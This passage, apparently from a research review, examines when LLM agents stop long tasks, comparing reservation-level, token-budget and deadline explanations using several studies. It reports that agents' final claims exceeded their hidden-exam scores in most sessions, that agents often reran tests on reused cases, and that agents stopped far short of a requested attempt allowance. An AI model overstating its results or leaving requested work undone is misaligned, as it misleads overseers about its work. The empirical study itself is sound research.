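Unsaturated sessions tended to end after a certain amount of transcript, which varied by model. Huang and Xiao measured this in new input tokens, excluding text the model reread from its cache. The fitted amounts ranged from 102,000 tokens for Claude Haiku 4.5 to about 1.3 million for GPT-5.6 Sol.

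The median amount varied surprisingly little between games. For six of the seven models with data from several games, the medians for different games were within a factor of 1.15 of each other. Sessions with the same model and game varied more, by a factor of two or three, so the fitted amount predicts a typical session much better than any particular one.

The limit on conversation length does not explain why most sessions ended. When a conversation gets too long, the software condenses it, which is called compaction. This had happened in only 38 of the 330 sessions whose endings the researchers plotted.

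These results favor a token budget over a reservation level, at least one within the range the agents reached. On the roguelike, the strongest models reached 90% of their final performance within the first 25% to 40% of a session and stayed there. If that performance had met their reservation level, they should have stopped much sooner.

However, the amount of transcript used may not fully explain when agents stop, because saturated sessions ended earlier. Huang and Xiao fitted a rule under which an agent stops when it has used its usual amount of transcript, or after some polishing once the task seems solved, whichever comes first. This rule predicted new sessions better than the transcript amount alone for seven of the nine models on which they could compare the two. They devised the rule after seeing the data, but an analysis they planned in advance agreed with it. A satisficer with limited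 patience would behave in much the same way.

GPT-6 Astra fits the value-based part of the rule best. All 14 of its natural stops came after evidence that it had solved the task, and after each failed test it made another edit and tested again. Its roguelike sessions lasted 0.5 to 1.1 hours, compared with 1.5 to 7.5 hours for Claude Fable 5. Because Astra always solved the task before it stopped, the researchers could not estimate how much transcript it would use on a task it couldn't solve.

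The transcript amount is not a firm limit, since some of GPT-5.6 Sol's Civilization sessions continued to sixteen times the fitted amount. One had lasted about 190 hours when the researchers ended it, and its program then won none of 16 hidden games. An agent still waiting for a satisfactory program would keep going like this. But the software had compacted Sol's Civilization conversations dozens of times, and Huang and Xiao connect the unusual length to repeatedly crossing the point of compaction.

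### When the stated limit changes

A researcher can test a deadline's influence directly by changing the deadline. Cole and colleagues ran six models on all 26 engineering tasks with eight time limits, from 1/128 of the normal limit to the full limit. For three of these limits, the table gives the average share of the limit each model used and its average hidden score. Shares can exceed 100% because the harness checks the time only between turns.

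| Model | Time used at 1/128, 1/8 and full limit | Score at 1/128, 1/8 and full limit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 88%, 85%, 86% | 2.9, 22.1, 54.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60%, 70%, 75% | 2.3, 14.4, 41.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 106%, 100%, 95% | 8.1, 27.6, 44.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 106%, 100%, 95% | 6.7, 26.6, 41.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 103%, 86%, 74% | 0.4, 5.0, 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 92%, 74%, 56% | 1.1, 6.6, 12.4 |

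Across all eight time limits, Fable used 82% to 88% of the time it had, and the two GPT models used nearly all of it. Fable's score when it stopped rose from 2.9 to 54.6 as the limit grew, so it wasn't stopping at one fixed score.

Opus is an even better test because it almost always stopped on its own. An agent with a fixed reservation level and very little time should usually fail to reach that level and work until the limit ends the run. At the shortest limit, only 1% of Opus's runs ended this way, although its average score was just 2.3.

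An agent aiming for a much better result might still submit early if it can't finish another attempt. Cole and colleagues read Opus's trajectories on five tasks, and on four of them Opus stopped when too little time remained for another change and a full check. But when they halved the time limit, the time Opus left unused fell to 60% to 67% of what it had been. The unused time should have stayed about the same if Opus was stopping only because another change and check of the usual length wouldn't fit. Opus seems to have also adjusted its pace to the limit.

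A stated time limit can affect an agent's score even when the agent doesn't need the extra time. On the fifth task, aircraft design, Opus scored 14.3 points higher when told it had eight hours instead of four (95% interval 8.2 to 20.7). No run reached its limit, and 38 of the 48 runs with the eight-hour limit finished within four hours. On storm-surge forecasting, Opus scored 7.1 points higher with the longer limit, and 40 of those 48 runs finished within four hours. If Opus stopped at a fixed reservation level, its scores should be similar under both limits.

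In the aircraft task, Opus had twelve test flights and used all of them in all 144 runs with the four-hour and eight-hour limits. It then submitted a median of 15 to 20 minutes after the last flight. With the eight-hour limit, it spread the flights out more, making the last one after a median of 79 minutes instead of 51. These stops resemble the fixed number of looks discussed earlier more than a reservation level. When Opus was told it had sixteen hours, it instead worked for a median of 2.6 hours after its last flight and scored another 10.8 points.

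GLM-5.3 did not respond to the time limit this way. It worked on the aircraft for 1.57 hours when told it had eight hours and 1.61 hours when told it had sixteen, and scored almost the same both times. A reservation level would explain this, but so would a fixed amount of work. Under both limits, GLM-5.3 stopped about 16 minutes after its twelfth flight.

An older study of web search has the same ambiguity. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro limits of 10, 30 and 100 searches without showing it how many remained. The model averaged 7.9, 13.8 and 14.2 searches. Agents stopped either because they thought they had a sufficient answer or because they were stuck. A confidence threshold could explain the first kind of stop but not the second, and the averages don't separate the two.

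### Starting a run with a good version

The link between value and time disappears if a researcher gives the agent a good version at the start. Cole and colleagues did something close to this in a follow-up experiment. They took versions that Opus had finished in earlier runs and gave each one to a new Opus run, which had one more hour and none of the earlier conversation.

Opus had itself decided to submit these versions, so if it used a fixed reservation level, it should have accepted them again. Yet it resubmitted the version unchanged in only 5 of 96 runs. But this is weak evidence against a fixed level, because the prompt said Opus had one more hour to improve the submission.

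A better test would randomly assign starting versions of different quality, give every run the same generous limit, and tell the agent it may submit immediately. An agent with a reservation level would submit the best versions at once and keep working on the worst, while one with a token budget would work about equally long on all of them.

### Stopping long before the allowance runs out

In most of these experiments, the agents had a limit they could use or ignore. Tan and colleagues instead assigned one agent to each of 16 prediction competitions and told it to make 180 attempts. Fourteen of the 16 agents stopped before using 90% of the allowance, after a median of 22.5 scored attempts, or 12.5% of the number requested.

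The agents had not overlooked the instruction, since all 14 mentioned the allowance while planning and 13 noted in their final review that they had not used it up. Eleven said they stopped early because the score had converged or reached a ceiling, or because further differences were within the noise. One agent stopped after 29 attempts and called its decision "a justified early stop".

These reasons concern what another attempt would add rather than whether the current score is high enough. In the standard model, the two questions are equivalent, because the best reservation level is the value at which another attempt is no longer worthwhile. An agent that underestimates the remaining options will therefore set its level too low. That may have happened here, since the full AgentGA system later reached a better development score in 11 of the 14 competitions.

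A rule of stopping after a set number of failed attempts does not explain all the runs either. The agents stopped a median of two attempts after their last improvement, but the number varied widely. In one competition, the agent stopped right after its 14th attempt improved the score. In another, the last improvement came about a fifth of the way through 26 attempts, and the agent made roughly 20 more before it stopped. A fixed level is consistent with the first run but not the second, because an agent that found its best version satisfactory should have stopped as soon as it produced it.

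Transcript length is another possible explanation. The 16 conversations ended at about 71,000 to 198,000 tokens, although the number of attempts ranged from 14 to 188. That spread is about as wide as the one Huang and Xiao found among sessions by the same model in the same game. The median conversation filled only 60% of the context window, so the agents still had room to continue.

Because each competition had its own scoring scale and only one such run, the records cannot provide a reservation level. Repeating one competition many times would be more useful, because the researcher could then compare runs that reached a given score after 10 attempts with runs that reached it after 40.

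### Passing a final check

Agents often run a test just before they submit, but the result may not be why they stop. Huang and Xiao found that sessions almost never ended on a failed test. But for seven of the nine models other than Astra, the last test usually re-evaluated an unchanged program, mostly on starting conditions the agent had already used. The agents also tended to write about finishing before that test, so they may have decided to stop first and run the test as confirmation. If so, the decision node belongs before the test, and its result isn't the value that led the agent to stop.

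*Done, But Still Working* (2026) found that coding agents repairing software usually kept working after their first passing test, and examined how much they could save by stopping at one of their own passing tests. Stopping at the best such point, chosen in hindsight, would have reduced Qwen3.6-27B's cost by 57% in one harness and 25% in another without reducing the number of tasks solved. Always stopping at the first passing test saved 24% to 31% but lowered the share of tasks solved by up to 3.9 percentage points, so some of the later work was useful.

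A passing result can also be misleading if the agent has used the same cases many times. Of 91 roguelike sessions that agents ended themselves, 65 finished with a test that contained no new starting conditions. Huang and Xiao tested whether this mattered by pausing sessions partway through and continuing each one in two copies, one with the old validation cases and one with a fresh set of the same kind. The agents did not know which set they had.

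For Claude Fable 5, nine of the twelve pairs started were finished, and fresh cases led to a better final program in all nine. The average gain was 12.4 percentage points (95% interval 4.6 to 20.1), or about ten more of the 80 hidden games. Sonnet 5 showed no clear effect in eight pairs, but three copies in each group never used the validation tool.

The result for Fable is what we would expect if agents apply a reservation level to the score they see. Old cases could make a program look satisfactory, while fresh ones would show that it wasn't and keep the agent working. But fresh cases also expose faults that the agent can fix, which would improve the program under any stopping rule. A researcher could separate these explanations by comparing the validation scores at which the two copies stopped. If both stopped at about the same score, but the copy with fresh cases needed more work to reach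 it, a reservation level would be a good explanation.

### Thresholds that these records could miss

The negative results mostly rule out fixed levels within the range that agents reached. An agent might have a higher level that it never reached and stop because it ran out of time, patience or ideas. This would explain why the unsaturated game sessions ended with transcripts of similar length and why Cole and colleagues saw the GPT models work until the deadline on tasks with plenty of room to improve.

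GPT-6 Astra's behavior in the two studies is consistent with this. It stopped soon after solving the games but used nearly all of its time on the engineering tasks, where its average score was 44.2. A high threshold accounts for both, but an agent that always aims for the highest possible score would behave the same way.

To support the explanation, a researcher would have to find tasks on which the agent sometimes crosses the supposed level. Making a task easier should then make the agent stop earlier, at values close to that level. If the agent still works for its usual amount of time whatever value it reaches, there is no reason to keep assuming a higher threshold.

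The reservation level could also depend on the stated limit. An agent with eight hours may reasonably aim higher than one with four, particularly if the extra time makes more ambitious designs possible. Opus's higher aircraft scores are compatible with this. But a separate level for each limit can fit almost any difference in average scores, so the test has to compare runs with the same limit. If the agent is using a reservation level, runs that reach a high score early should also stop early.

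Finally, the agent may compare its reservation level with its own estimate of its work's value. In the sessions Huang and Xiao studied, the agents' own test results had no consistent bias, but their final claims exceeded the result on the hidden exam in 10 of 12 cases from sessions with a time limit and 8 of 9 from sessions without one. A researcher who knows only the final claim may therefore get a different threshold from one who uses the agent's test results.

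A reservation level applied to believed value would still have to explain why Opus considered a much weaker aircraft good enough when it had four hours, and why the agent that made 20 more attempts suddenly accepted a version it already had. Changes in belief might explain either case, but the researcher would need estimates recorded during the run to show that those changes occurred.

### When almost every game is a win

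Astra's stops in solved games are the clearest sign that value affects when it stops, but they are a poor way to locate a threshold. Its roguelike programs cleared 97.9% of the hidden games on average. An agent that accepts anything above 95% and one that accepts only a perfect score will both continue at 50% and stop at 100%, so their records differ only when a score falls between 95% and 100%.

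An agent that stops after clearing 58 of 60 games has accepted an imperfect result, but it may believe that nobody could clear the other two. A perfect test result also doesn't mean that a program is perfect, since one that clears 97.9% of games will clear all 60 in a test about 28% of the time.

The StarCraft II criterion is even less precise. On the highest difficulty, one of Astra's programs won 12 of 16 hidden games. A program that wins three-quarters of its games has a 42% chance of winning three in a row, so three consecutive wins can make a task look solved when the program still has considerable room to improve.

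The same ceiling affected the fresh-validation test with Claude Opus 5. The researchers completed both copies in all twelve pairs, but the median program already cleared all 80 hidden games when they split each session. Fresh cases therefore had little left to improve, and they made no clear difference.

A threshold is easier to identify on a task like the menu of server configurations, where continuing stops being worthwhile well below the maximum.
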